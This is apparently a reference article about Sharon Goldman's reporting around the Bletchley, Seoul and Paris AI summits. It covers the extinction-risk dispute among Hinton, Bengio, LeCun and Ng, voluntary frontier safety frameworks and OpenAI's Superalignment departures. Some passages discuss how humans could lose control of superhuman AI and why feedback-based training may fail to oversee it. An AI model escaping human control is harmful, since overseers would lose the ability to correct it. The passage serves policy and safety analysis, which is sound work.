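# Sharon Goldman's coverage of the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Paris

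## Who Sharon Goldman is and what the AI summits were

Sharon Goldman is a New Jersey journalist who has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since April 2022, first for the technology site VentureBeat and then, from March 2024 to June 2026, for the business magazine Fortune. During those years, governments held the first three summits in an international series on AI: at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The official emphasis shifted from the dangers of the most powerful AI systems at Bletchley to "action" and economic opportunity by Paris. Goldman wrote mostly about the companies that make these systems and the people who run, leave or argue with those companies.

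### From VentureBeat to Fortune

Goldman came to AI from general business and technology writing. She freelanced for CIO.com, Business Insider, Adweek and Modern Jeweler, according to *Fortune's Goldman departing to start new venture* (Roush, 2026), an item on the trade site Talking Biz News. VentureBeat, where she also wrote a column, gave her the AI beat about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She panicked at first, she recalled in *A new day, a new dawn, a new role*, her Substack post about moving to Fortune, and then spent two years learning from engineers, executives, researchers, lawyers and policy people. She said in the post that she hoped to give balanced reporting on a field full of hype.

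Goldman's first article in Fortune's author index, on Amazon's alliance with the AI company Anthropic, is dated 28 March 2024. Less than three weeks later, in *AI leaders tackle tough questions at Fortune Brainstorm AI London*, Goldman (2024) introduced herself to readers of Eye on AI, Fortune's AI newsletter. She was filling in that day for her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who was running the magazine's London conference. Several reporters, including Goldman and Kahn, took turns writing Eye on AI, so an issue is evidence of Goldman's views only if she signed it.

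Goldman left Fortune in June 2026 and started her own newsletter and podcast about what happens when AI "meets the real world" (Roush, 2026, *Goldman launches Ground Level AI*).

### Reports, columns and newsletters

Goldman argues for her own views mainly in her columns and in the signed essays that usually open her newsletter issues. The rest of an issue consists of short news items, links to colleagues' articles and sometimes a calendar of events. In her news reports, she describes what happened and leaves most of the judging to the people she quotes.

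In the London issue of her newsletter, Goldman passed on a remark by Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the research group EleutherAI, who compared asking Big Tech to police AI with asking oil companies to solve climate change. Two weeks later, when Google, Microsoft and Meta had just reported their earnings and their enormous spending on AI, Goldman (2024) herself asked in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* whether such companies should also decide which AI systems are safe. The Center for AI Policy praised the question in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) and answered that the companies already do, because nobody in the US government has the power to stop them from releasing an unsafe system.

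*AI music may be having a moment* (Goldman, 2024) was even more personal. Goldman, a part-time songwriter who has released almost a hundred songs, wrote that she felt far more strongly about companies training AI on her songs than on her articles. The essay opened an issue of Data Sheet, Fortune's daily technology newsletter. Her colleague David Meyer curated that edition, so its news items do not show what Goldman chose to cover. Her Eye on AI issues were more fully her own work. For example, a news item in the London issue includes a comment that the cofounder of a Tokyo AI company made to her that week.

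News and opinion do overlap. Goldman's *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) ran with ordinary news in Fortune's Tech section, and its headline is critical of the company. But editors often write headlines, so a headline alone is weak evidence of a reporter's opinion.

### The three summits

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked on the Enigma code in the Second World War. Attendance was by invitation. More than 150 representatives came, according to a British speaker at a Brookings (2023) event later that month. They included heads of government, ministers, and people from companies, universities and civil society groups.

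The British government limited the agenda to frontier AI. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, quote the official definition, which covers models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so a model that counted as frontier AI at Bletchley may have dropped out of the category by the Paris summit because newer models had overtaken it.

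That agenda favoured long-term risks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, credits the government with defining the summit's scope precisely, and notes that both the summit and Sunak's public conversation with Elon Musk on 2 November pushed these risks to the front of the debate. The gravest is existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers disagree sharply about how seriously to take it.

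Some of the sceptics also doubt the motives of the companies that talk about it. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that the leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists. A related charge is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. For example, a law might oblige every developer to pay for months of safety tests before releasing a model. A company with Google's income could absorb the cost, but a university group that gives its models away might have to stop. The charge is hard to prove or refute from the outside, because a company that sincerely fears its own technology would ask for much the same law.

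Some critics suspect the companies of wanting rules, while the Center for AI Policy complains that there are hardly any and that no government has a veto. Goldman's question about who decides what is safe matters to both.

Britain's practical response was an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The institute needs access to the models to test them, and Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that Sunak had announced early access for governments to AI companies' systems, with few details about how it would work.

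South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its official title, the AI Seoul Summit, dropped the word "safety". France called the third the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. It ran in Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025 and was far larger than Bletchley. techUK, a British industry association, counted nearly a hundred countries and over a thousand participants from business and civil society.

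Each summit produced a document, but none of the three is legally binding. Unlike a treaty, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on in 2023, creates no legal duties. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* describes it as a letter of intent without clear steps towards regulation. The Seoul document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, contains voluntary promises by 16 companies. A company that breaks one may embarrass itself, but the document provides no penalty. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

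People disagree about whether this makes the meetings worthless. CSIS judged Bletchley a substantive contribution to AI governance, and *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, also defended it as a step forward. Their case is reasonable, since the first meeting got the United States and China to sign the same text. But no court or inspector enforces the promises, so much of the checking on whether companies keep them falls to outsiders, including reporters.

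### What Goldman published around each summit

For Bletchley there is one article to consider, a VentureBeat report on a public argument about existential risk among four well-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. It does not mention the summit, and the online copy has no byline or date. It probably appeared within days of the summit's opening on 1 November, because it describes the argument as taking place over the past few days, and Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) covered the same argument on opening day. Goldman is the likely author, but this is an inference from the fact that AI was her beat at VentureBeat.

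Goldman's work at Fortune is much better documented. The magazine's author index gives the date, section and co-authors of each article. Its entries from before, during and after the week of the Seoul summit show Goldman publishing two or three times a week.

| Date (2024) | Subject | Section | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Who should decide whether AI is safe | Newsletter (Eye on AI) | |
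| 1 May | The valuation of CoreWeave, an AI computing company | Tech | |
| 1 May | High valuations and hiring at AI startups | Tech | Allie Garfinkle |
| 6 May | The "godmother" of AI and her startup | Newsletter | |
| 7 May | Rivalry between Microsoft and OpenAI | Newsletter | |
| 8 May | OpenAI's plan to protect creators' work | Tech | |
| 9 May | TikTok's labels for AI-generated posts | Tech | |
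| 15 May | Google's I/O conference | Tech | |
| 17 May | A senior OpenAI researcher's resignation over safety | Tech | Jeremy Kahn |
| 17 May | AI music and human songwriters | Newsletter (Data Sheet) | |
| 21 May | Scale AI's $1 billion funding round | Tech | |
| 23 May | OpenAI's "week of chaos" | Tech | |
| 28 May | Shareholder votes on AI at Meta and Alphabet | Tech | |

On the day the Seoul summit opened, Goldman published an exclusive about funding for Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. Her two articles closest to the summit's subject, published on 17 and 23 May, were about OpenAI, one of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

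Before the Paris summit, Goldman was covering competition in AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had alarmed American investors in January 2025 with a capable model that it said had cost little to train. Fortune's index lists four articles by Goldman over five days that dealt with DeepSeek or with US controls on chip exports to China.

| Date (2025) | Subject | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | Tech |
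| 27 January | DeepSeek and open-source AI | Tech |
| 29 January | Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on chip exports to China | Tech |
| 30 January | IBM's chief executive on DeepSeek | Tech |
| 31 January | Reid Hoffman's book on AI, and his view of DeepSeek | Tech |
| 6 February | OpenAI cofounder John Schulman's move to Mira Murati's startup | Tech |

The last of these came out on the summit's first day. Goldman followed it with an article about Elon Musk on 11 February, the day the summit closed, and a newsletter issue on 18 February. Kahn wrote Fortune's main dispatch from Paris.

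None of Goldman's Fortune headlines from these weeks concerns the Seoul or Paris summit, so Bletchley is the only one of the three with even a probable article by her on the questions before the delegates. The headlines are not conclusive, because a newsletter issue can contain short items that its headline does not mention. The Data Sheet issue of 17 May 2024 has nothing on Seoul. The calendar in her Eye on AI issue of 16 April runs to August and includes Microsoft's Build conference, on 21 to 23 May, but not the Seoul summit that same week. A passing mention of Seoul remains possible in the newsletters of 30 April, 6 May and 7 May 2024, as does one of Paris in that of 18 February 2025.

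No known source places Goldman at any of the three summits. She often tells her readers where she is. She wrote that she had watched some of the London conference by livestream and wished she had been there, and in July 2025 she signed off from a research conference in Vancouver by saying she was ready to go home to New Jersey (Goldman, 2025). The lack of any such remark about Bletchley, Seoul or Paris suggests that she did not go, but the evidence is weak because reporters sometimes attend a meeting and publish nothing about it.

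## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the dispute over extinction risk

In the week the Bletchley summit opened, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were arguing in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity. VentureBeat's report on the argument, which Goldman probably wrote, mentions a paper that Hinton, Bengio and 22 others had released the week before. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, the paper came out three days before Hinton's 27 October lecture in Toronto. The report therefore dates from the week beginning Monday 30 October 2023.

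The evidence that Goldman wrote the report on the four researchers is weaker and less specific than the evidence for several related VentureBeat articles, whose online copies also lack bylines. The file name of the illustration on the site's report about President Biden's executive order on AI begins with "sharogold", which points to Goldman. Two later pieces ran under the title of her column, The AI Beat.

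### The argument among the four researchers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Ng cofounded the research group Google Brain in 2011 and later founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI. The four were old friends and had mostly been optimists about AI until 2023. A year earlier, LeCun and Hinton had both told VentureBeat that critics were wrong to say deep learning had "hit a wall".

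Ng had started the latest round of the dispute by telling the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some risks of AI to shut down competition and bring on strict regulation. In his newsletter, The Batch, he wrote that his greatest fear was that overhyped risks, such as human extinction, would help lobbyists win "stifling regulations that suppress open-source and crush innovation".

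Open-source software is free for anyone to read, change and reuse. An AI developer can do something similar by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that others can run it on their own computers. A law that held developers responsible for every later use of a model would make publishing weights very hard. In the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023* (2023), a panel discussion held that November, Ng said he had not expected to spend so much of the year persuading governments not to outlaw open source or make it impractical. *Bengio, Too, Is Anxious About AI*, an item in his newsletter, accepts that AI poses hazards and treats the open question as which of them matter most.

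Hinton objected on X to the idea that the extinction risk was a Big Tech conspiracy. He had quit Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which such a conspiracy would not easily explain.

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its models. He joked that at least one big company was open-sourcing its AI and not lying about existential risk, but added that he hadn't used the word "lying". He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. He blamed a "superiority complex" that led them to believe that they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. He also thought they were mistaken to believe that superhuman AI would arrive soon and have all the characteristics of current large language models, the systems behind chatbots. DailyAI reported a harsher remark, in which LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google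 DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". That accusation is compatible with his view that some leaders were genuinely worried, since people also lobby for things they sincerely believe in.

Bengio's worry was newer. In an opinion piece for Canada's Globe and Mail, he wrote that it had grown steadily over the year since ChatGPT appeared, and that thoughts of his grandson's future kept him up at night. In his answer to LeCun, reported by Business Insider, he fully accepted LeCun's timeline, in which AI might plausibly reach human-level abilities in a few years to a few decades, but he thought that there was too much uncertainty and that the stakes were too high. He did not believe that the AI systems of 2023 were anywhere near posing an existential risk. He and LeCun disagreed more about how much precaution an uncertain danger deserves than about when powerful AI might arrive.

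VentureBeat's report is mostly about the researchers' motives and barely covers how people might lose control of an AI system. CSIS's analysis of the summit takes its explanation from a July 2023 blog post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only if the raters can recognise a bad answer. Leike and Sutskever expected the method to fail as models outpaced human abilities, and said that nobody yet knew how to control an AI much more intelligent than people. They hoped to have a technical solution by 2027. LeCun's complaint about large language models is relevant here because, if superhuman AI turns out to work very differently from them, the weakness of today's training methods is less informative about it.

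*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by Hinton, Bengio and 22 colleagues, calls for companies and governments to devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety, VentureBeat reported.

### The regulatory capture argument

Ng claimed that the danger of extinction is exaggerated and that big companies will use the fear of it to obtain rules that hurt their competitors. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. For example, a large drug company may be glad that clinical trials are too expensive for its smaller rivals, but untested drugs can still kill people. Evidence that a company would profit from a rule is a reason to read the rule closely and look for witnesses who would not profit, but it does not settle whether the danger exists.

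Hinton is fairly credible by that standard, because he left the company that employed him. But his sincerity only rebuts the accusation that he is lying. LeCun accepted that some of the people who worried about extinction were sincere but still thought they were mistaken, and sincere experts have often been wrong about the future of their own field.

The paper's other authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several people with ties to AI companies. Its acknowledgements list Jeff Clune as an adviser to Google DeepMind and Gillian Hadfield as a policy adviser to OpenAI until 2023. Several others had senior posts at AI or technology companies. These ties could raise suspicion, but the budget proposal would be a poor way to hurt small competitors, because a third of a small budget is a small sum. Rules with a high fixed cost, such as months of compulsory testing, fit Ng's charge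 much better.

Meta also had a commercial interest in the dispute. It had built its AI strategy partly on giving models away and stood to lose from limits on open release. If such an interest disqualifies OpenAI's warnings, the same is true of Meta's reassurances, and neither company's view should count for much without supporting arguments.

Those arguments are largely about what happens once a model is public. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published at the time of the summit, admitted that people can abuse openly available models, but said that closed products have the same problem and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

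The main objection is that a developer cannot recall a published model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models consider this their great strength, because no single company can control who uses them. Both sides have a point, and the balance depends on how much damage the model could do. Outside scrutiny is very valuable for a model that writes mediocre essays, but less so for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the model is already public by the time outsiders discover that ability.

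The accusation of regulatory capture has long outlasted the argument on X. Vice President JD Vance made it at the Paris summit in 2025, and Axios reported in July 2026 that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, were making it again over the scrutiny of open models.

### The executive order and the backers of AI safety

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order of more than 100 pages. It required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for red-team testing, in which testers attack a model before its release to find its weaknesses. The order also covered privacy, bias, jobs and visas for skilled workers. VentureBeat's *Biden AI exec order rolls out to applause, concerns of overreach*, the report with the "sharogold"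 illustration, mentions the summit only in a sentence saying that Vice President Kamala Harris would speak there.

Most of the report consists of reactions to the order. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, told VentureBeat that she was happily surprised by how broad it was. She especially welcomed the rules on how federal agencies buy AI, which her group had wanted for years. Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark liked the emphasis on testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that heavy-handed rules would damage American competitiveness and even national security. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, found much to like but said that the order's effect would depend on its exact wording, its enforcement, and how much of it was binding. The summit's documents can be judged by the same three criteria.

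In December, Goldman's VentureBeat article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* covered the danger that criminals or hostile states might steal a model. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told her that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the one file that holds the weights. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, had written a report on the same problem. They warned that a thief with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

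A few days later, on 19 December, she published a VentureBeat column, *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, admitting that she had missed part of the story. Many of the people and institutions in her earlier article, she wrote, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Some of its wealthiest supporters regard preventing an AI catastrophe as a top priority. Politico had reported that RAND researchers helped to shape the executive order's requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also sat on the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board. Goldman found further links herself, some on the movement's web forum.

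Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, gave Goldman two answers. The first was that effective altruists had until recently been among the few groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. The second was that the order's rules on protecting weights came from voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before the RAND report. The second answer is a good defence of the report, but it doesn't address what other people at RAND may have contributed to the order.

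Ng feared the influence of companies seeking protection from their rivals for financial gain, whereas Goldman described the influence of donors who fear extinction and may be sincere, with nothing to gain. In the column, Goldman asked whether the beliefs of people in AI security matter if the work needs doing. She answered that they matter to her and to others who want transparency from companies and policymakers. That is a modest demand, and it doesn't assume that anyone has acted in bad faith. In a follow-up, VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, she reported deep concern about the movement's influence in Washington, but some of the people she interviewed also thought that longer-term risks deserved a place in the policy debate.

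### What the summit produced

On 1 November, the delegates agreed to work together on the risks of AI, Chan and Lawless (2023) reported for the Associated Press. In the Bletchley Declaration, they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Because a catastrophe could be a huge cyberattack as well as an AI system that escapes human control, a government could sign without taking a side in the dispute among the four researchers.

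The compromise pleased people with different worries. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* quotes Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the focus on existential risk, who was "pleasantly surprised" at the range of risks in the text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risk, saw an international consensus that future systems could do catastrophic harm.

The closed sessions went further than the Declaration. Participants discussed whether to pause the development of the next generation of frontier models, according to DW's *AI: Doomers and tech bosses at odds at Bletchley Park summit*. In the British government's summary of the talks, "existential threat" refers to a danger to democracy, human rights and equality, which is far from what Hinton meant. CSIS notes that the delegates also resolved to define decisions that people should never hand over to an AI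 system.

The most practical result was a plan for governments and leading companies to test frontier models together, before and after release. Britain already had a taskforce for evaluating such models, which became its AI Safety Institute. In a progress report reproduced in *On the UK Summit*, the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that he expected a handful of companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could be another significant jump in ability. The testing plan was voluntary, so it was weak by Marcus's standard. DeepLearning.AI, Ng's company, overstated the outcome in *AI Safety Summit Mulls Risks* when it reported that the participants had "agreed to regulate AI". The Declaration did not restrict open-source models, and the summit did not produce the regulation Ng dreaded.

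In London on the summit's first day, Harris accepted that AI might enable cyberattacks and biological weapons on a scale that could endanger humanity, but argued that governments must also act on the harm it was already doing. She suggested that when a faulty algorithm takes away an old man's health insurance, the harm is existential for him. Partnership on AI reported that she also announced a $200 million initiative by ten charitable foundations for AI that protects people's rights and includes workers. Private donors were therefore funding work on present harms as well as on catastrophe, and Goldman's case for openness about who funds AI safety applies equally to both.

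Bengio became chair of an international scientific review that the summit had commissioned. The latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). He now also promotes "scientist AI", which is designed to make honest and reliable predictions. Hinton has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, while LeCun, who has left Meta to start his own company, remains a sceptic. The Current reported that Ng and Hinton still disagreed about the risks when they appeared together in Las Vegas in 2026, but agreed that education would decide whether AI benefits society.

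## Seoul, May 2024: company promises and the departures at OpenAI

Governments had made most of the promises at Bletchley, but on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI), Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai.

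Four days before the companies made their promises in Seoul, one of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers quit, complaining about OpenAI's priorities. Goldman reported on the resignation but not on the promises.

### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which sets out what the framework must contain. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced. It then tests its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and tracks how close each one is to a threshold. If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows steps it wrote in advance and continues only if it judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that,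 it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides a chatbot must never help an amateur make a nerve agent. Before releasing a new model, it asks chemists to try to get that help. If they succeed, the company can train the model to refuse, filter its answers and ask the chemists to try again. If the chemists still succeed, the company has to withhold the model. It may also have to stop developing it, because a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model.

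Under the text, each company sets its own thresholds and should do so with input from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". It can base a threshold on a model's abilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. Two companies could therefore set different thresholds for the same ability without breaking their promises. The text does require each company to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. Governments had no common standard. At the end of the summit, according to the UK government, 27 countries agreed to start developing shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons.

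In *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, Fortune's report on the Seoul announcement, Sloan (2024) pointed out that the agreement defined no specific thresholds. The "kill switch" in the headline is a policy under which companies would halt their own work, rather than a device for turning off a dangerous AI. Companies remained vague the following year, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

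A company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Companies may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share those details with their home governments where appropriate.

Companies face no penalty for breaking their word, so only public pressure remains to hold them to it. The frameworks could make that pressure more effective, because it is easier to hold a company to a written threshold than to a general statement of concern. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the official announcement that he expected the commitments to help people judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that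 other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Goldman on who decides what is safe

On the day of the announcement, Fortune ran Sloan's report and an AI newsletter by Jeremy Kahn about Microsoft and OpenAI. Goldman's newsletter four days earlier was about AI music. Its closest links to the summit were a short note on the European Commission's demand for information about Microsoft's Bing and a link to a colleague's article on AI policy in the US Senate. Four other pieces she wrote or co-wrote that spring deal with whether companies can be trusted to police themselves, but none mentions a summit by name.

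The Eye on AI issue of 30 April, the earliest, is the closest to the subject. The US Department of Homeland Security had just announced a 22-member board to advise it on protecting power grids, airports and other infrastructure from AI threats. Goldman noted that many of its members were chief executives of the companies behind the AI boom, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google alone had spent $12 billion on capital projects in the latest quarter, nearly double what it spent a year earlier.

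Goldman quoted two opposite answers to her question of whether such companies should decide what is safe. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru had posted that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had told the Wall Street Journal that the executives understood that the board's mission was not about business development. The piece included no reply from the companies on the board, but it quoted Yann LeCun of Meta, which had been left off. "We were snubbed," he wrote. Goldman thought that the board needed advice from companies that would be running AI inside critical infrastructure, but that supporters of open-source AI would eventually have to be part of the plan.

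Goldman wrote about the board three weeks before the Seoul commitments, so she could not compare the two. Six of the nine companies whose chiefs she listed signed in Seoul, as did Meta and xAI, the board's two big absentees. The Seoul group was therefore more open to companies that publish their models. It also had more power over the result, because the signatories were to write the rules they would follow, while the board could only advise the government.

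Her newsletter also cites a Politico report from the day before that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to its models for testing before release. Goldman wrote that this showed "the limits of voluntary commitments". The testing plan came from Bletchley, though she mentions only Rishi Sunak and his institute. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, summarised the same report and said Anthropic hadn't given access either, which left Google DeepMind as the only one of the four that had. Anthropic's Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

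All four developers then signed in Seoul. The Bletchley plan was worded so loosely that it is hard to say whether anyone broke it, and Clark may be right about the practical difficulties. Even so, it was the best available test of whether companies keep summit promises, and after six months most had not delivered.

### The resignation over "shiny products"

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote the 2023 blog post on controlling superhuman AI and led Superalignment, the OpenAI team working on the problem. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike followed a couple of days later. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's reasons on 17 May in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.

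The article relies on posts on X. Leike and Sutskever, who led the same team, left OpenAI within days of each other. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He urged the remaining employees to change the culture. Sutskever's farewell was much warmer, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Goldman and Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into its wider research.

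Their article came out just after noon and contains no reply from OpenAI to Leike's charge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did respond, writing that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do", and the company confirmed that it was spreading the team's members across its research groups, according to 10News. The next day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a joint statement, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. They said that they took their role very seriously and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to mean that OpenAI preferred to test real products as it developed them rather than prepare for a hypothetical superhuman AI.

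This disagreement is about method as well as how much the company cared. Testing real products works well if dangerous abilities appear gradually and people have time to respond, but badly if the response depends on research that takes years. The Seoul commitments need both testing and research, because a company has to test its models to know that one has crossed a threshold, and then needs a safeguard that works. If nobody has invented one, the company can keep its promise only by stopping.

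On the morning the Seoul summit's promises became public, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team had never received the computing resources OpenAI had publicly promised it. He cited unnamed people familiar with the team.

### OpenAI's "week of chaos"

Two days later, on 23 May, Goldman drew these stories together. The trouble at OpenAI now included the missing computing power, leaks about aggressive tactics against former employees, and Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. Goldman wrote that the company seemed to be "on the brink of a civil war". She attributed this partly to a clash between early employees, who had joined a research lab, and hundreds of newer ones, many from product, sales and marketing.

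Goldman was more willing to judge here than in most of her news reports. She wrote that Altman's direct part in the departures was unclear, but that it was difficult to imagine the tone he set had nothing to do with them. Her inference is plausible, since so many of the people leaving had worked on safety, policy or governance, but no insider confirms it in the article.

Goldman's main outside source was Daniel Newman, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who saw "little signs of stress fractures" and wondered whether the company could implode. He also called Altman "probably the steadiest hand to run the ship". Newman was concerned with OpenAI's prospects as a business, while the criticism on safety came from Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had announced her departure the day before. Krueger wrote that technology companies can disempower their critics by sowing division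 among them. Goldman added, fairly, that Krueger also described many colleagues still working on policy and ethics, and that dozens of employees remained in AI safety. But Goldman did not include Altman and Brockman's statement, which was already five days old, and the article has no other reply from the company.

On the summit's first day, an AFP report carried by The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), noted that the meeting came days after OpenAI confirmed disbanding the team. Goldman's article appeared the day after the summit closed but does not make this connection.

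Disbanding the team did not break the Seoul commitments. OpenAI already had a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which Krueger's note listed among the work still going on. The computing promise is a closer parallel because it was voluntary and public like the commitments, though more precise than most of them. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI failed to keep it, and the public found out only because people who knew the team's work talked to a reporter. The Seoul text commits companies to giving safety work "sufficient resources" but sets no amount, and a company might well treat its spending on computing as a commercial secret. Outsiders would then depend on insiders again, which makes the reported tactics against former employees a problem for oversight as well as public relations.

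The departures continued. Goldman's follow-up in Fortune (2024) that August named eight more people who had left, among them the cofounder John Schulman.

### The shareholder votes at Meta and Alphabet

In *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*, Goldman (2024) described shareholder proposals led by Arjuna Capital, an activist investor group, that asked Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to report on how their AI might create and spread misinformation. The Meta proposal called for a yearly report on the risks to the company and to public welfare, the steps Meta planned to take and how it would measure their success. The article came out on 28 May, after a week in which Google's new AI search had produced advice to put glue on pizza.

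This is the only one of the four pieces with full replies from the criticized companies. Meta's board pointed to its existing work on responsible AI and called the report "unnecessary". Alphabet's board said its risk frameworks, policies and tools already provided a foundation for dealing with the problem. Goldman also quoted Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, who had presented a similar proposal at Microsoft in December 2023. He accused Microsoft of releasing AI "without the appropriate guardrails", and his proposal received 21% of the shareholder vote.

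Goldman does not mention that Meta and Google had both signed the Seoul commitments a week before. The shareholders' request looks much like a safety framework, with risks, remedies and a way of checking them. But the Seoul frameworks deal with severe risks from the most advanced models, while the shareholders were asking about harm from products already in use. A company could sincerely accept the Seoul commitments and think the shareholders' request redundant, but it is also easier for a company to agree to a document when it will write the standards itself.

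Goldman expected both proposals to fail because the founders of the two companies hold shares with extra votes, but thought strong support could still send management a message. Open MIC, which campaigned for the Meta proposal, reported in its press release *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* that 53.6% of independent shareholders voted in favour. Their shares carried one vote each, while insiders' shares carried ten.

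## Paris, February 2025: from safety to opportunity

Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before world leaders met in Paris, and within hours he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day he and Sam Altman announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. Goldman's articles over the next ten days are mostly about money and competition with China.

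### Goldman on the race with China

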